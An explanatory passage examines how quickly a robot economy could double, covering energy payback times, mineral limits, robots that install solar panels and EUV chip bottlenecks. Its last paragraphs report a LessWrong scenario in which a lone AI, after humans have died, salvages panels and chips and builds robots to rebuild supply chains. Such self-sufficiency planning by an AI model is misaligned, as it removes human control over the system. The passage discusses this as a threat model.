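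So energy need not stop a robot economy from doubling in about a month, even under some pessimistic assumptions. But the 16-day doubling time is only the limit set by energy. The robots, trucks and computers would have to double just as quickly, and the design does not show that they could.

Minerals would become a problem after a few doublings. A system of 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present energy use, would need more iodine and caesium than all known reserves contain. A system that started at present energy use and doubled every 16 days would reach that size in 40 days. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and solar cells made with other perovskites might not need caesium.

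### What the model assumes about labour

Binder's model shows that the energy supply is slow to multiply, but it cannot show whether that supply is hard to automate, because it assumes robots can already replace human workers. It treats robots as machines with a price and a power demand. For building pylons, it assumes that a robot using 1 kilowatt needs the same hours as a human crew, 24 per tonne.

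The number of robots this implies is small. A line that carries one gigawatt over 1,000 kilometres needs about 13,000 tonnes of pylons, or 312,000 hours of work. To finish them in 16 days, the force would need

312,000 ÷ (16 × 24) ≈ 800 robots

working around the clock at a human pace. The difficult part is making a robot that can bolt steel together 40 metres above the ground in wind, and the model takes that for granted.

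An industry that multiplies slowly can still be easy to automate. Large solar farms need fewer staff per megawatt of capacity than other common power plants, though solar power has by far the longest payback time in Binder's table. Oil and gas extraction has a payback time of only 41 days, but the refineries it supplies need thousands of skilled people for a maintenance turnaround. A force short of capable robots might reasonably choose solar power despite its slower growth.

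The one-year design has one advantage for automation, which is that it replaces much of the repair work with manufacturing. A robot that would struggle to repair a damaged panel could roll out a new sheet of film, a job it would do the same way thousands of times. The factories would also last only a year, so the force could scrap a worn-out smelter instead of overhauling it. Storms, fires and bombs would still cause damage that varied from one case to the next.

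Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show robot industry could expand rapidly but give very little indication of how likely that is. That seems fair, since people might regulate the factories, keep much of the output for themselves, or never build robots that are good enough.

### Robots that install solar panels

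Robots already help build solar farms. The work suits them well because a large farm has hundreds of thousands of identical panels in straight rows. In 2025 a robot made by the Chinese company Leapting mounted almost 10,000 panels at the Culcairn solar farm in New South Wales. At about 600 watts each, those panels have a total capacity of about 6 megawatts.

In early 2026 Maximo, a robotics business set up by the American power company AES, reported that its robots had installed 100 megawatts of panels at the Bellefield solar farm in California. This is roughly seventeen times the Culcairn figure, though several robots shared the work. By comparison, people and ordinary machines installed more than 600 gigawatts worldwide in 2025, or about 100 megawatts every hour and a half.

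These robots lift heavy panels onto steel frames that human crews have already put up. People still bring the pallets, supervise the robots, check the fastenings and connect the cables, so robots are far from building a solar farm alone. AES has said that a Maximo robot can roughly halve the time it takes to install panels.

Binder's film would remove the need for frames and heavy lifting. But nobody has yet demonstrated a machine that can lay kilometres of it over rough ground and make reliable electrical connections.

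### Chips might run out before electricity

In Binder's table, computing reproduces itself in ten days with present technology, faster than any other industry. Some readers doubted this because they expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Production of these chips depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines.

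*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* puts ASML's capacity at about 65 EUV machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. Chip factories have roughly 300 in use. Doubling that number at the present pace would take

300 ÷ 65 = 4.6 years.

The world's solar capacity, by contrast, more than doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. On current trends, the machines for making advanced chips are growing in number more slowly than solar capacity is expanding. But the essay considers a world where AI does the engineering and planning without humanoid robots to do the physical work, whereas in Binder's model robots could build more lithography machines too.

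Binder replied to the readers that chips are only a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could offset long lead times by expanding chip production early. Binder also conceded that the tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. That is a serious weakness, because the tables group the most advanced processors with the cheap chips in washing machines. In the study of solar power, Binder acknowledges that chips, robots and vehicles have longer supply chains than power systems and could well hold growth back more than power systems do.

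The solar farms would also need chips, because their converters use silicon switches. These are much simpler than AI chips and do not require EUV machines, but the factory that makes them would have to run for 151 days before the energy passing through it matched the energy used to build it, compared with 16 days for the aluminium cell.

An AI system that had lost its human workers would at first have to rely on equipment that people had left behind. In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, Steven Byrnes, the author of *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that chips would be much more likely than solar panels to limit such a system. Rooftop panels are designed to last 25 to 30 years and would probably keep working long after that. There are also many ways to make a solar cell, and Byrnes suspected that at least one would be fairly simple compared with making chips.

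A rough calculation supports this. The world had about 2.5 terawatts of solar capacity at the start of 2026. If it averages 15 percent of its peak output, it produces 375 gigawatts, enough to run

375,000,000 kW ÷ 2 kW ≈ 190 million AI chips,

which is far more than anyone has built. Most of the panels are wired to public grids, however, and many rooftop systems switch themselves off when the grid fails. Robots would have to rewire them and add batteries.

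Byrnes discussed the same idea in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a post about how quickly a powerful AI might emerge. He imagined that everyone had died except for one capable AI, which ran on a single chip and controlled a solar panel and two robots. It could collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres and build more robots from scrap. Another commenter objected that power grids would collapse within days. After Byrnes pointed out that the panel did not need a grid, the commenter agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

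A robot economy would eventually have to make new chips. Byrnes suggested drawing the patterns with electron beams, which is far slower than EUV lithography but uses much simpler machines. Matching the output of one modern factory would take square kilometres of these machines. No company would build that many, but an AI with decades to spare might.

Other LessWrong users thought the robots would fail before the chips did. Each robot made from salvaged car parts would probably be a little less precise than the one that built it, and the work would wear out the original. If so, the AI could have working panels and chips but no robots capable of maintaining them.
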